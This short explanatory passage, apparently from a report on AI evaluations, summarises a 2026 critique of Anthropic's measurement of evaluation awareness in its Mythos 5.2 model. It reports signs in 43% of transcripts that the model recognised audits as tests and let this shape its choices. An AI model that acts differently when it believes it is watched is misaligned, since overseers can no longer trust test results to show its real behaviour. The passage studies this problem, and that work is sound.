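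Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. Anthropic released the next versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, in November 2026. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company searched models' internal activity for signs that a model had treated an audit as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. Anthropic found such signs in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. As cheema points out, the card gives little indication of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. If a newer model scores better on honesty, some of the improvement could come from recognizing the test.
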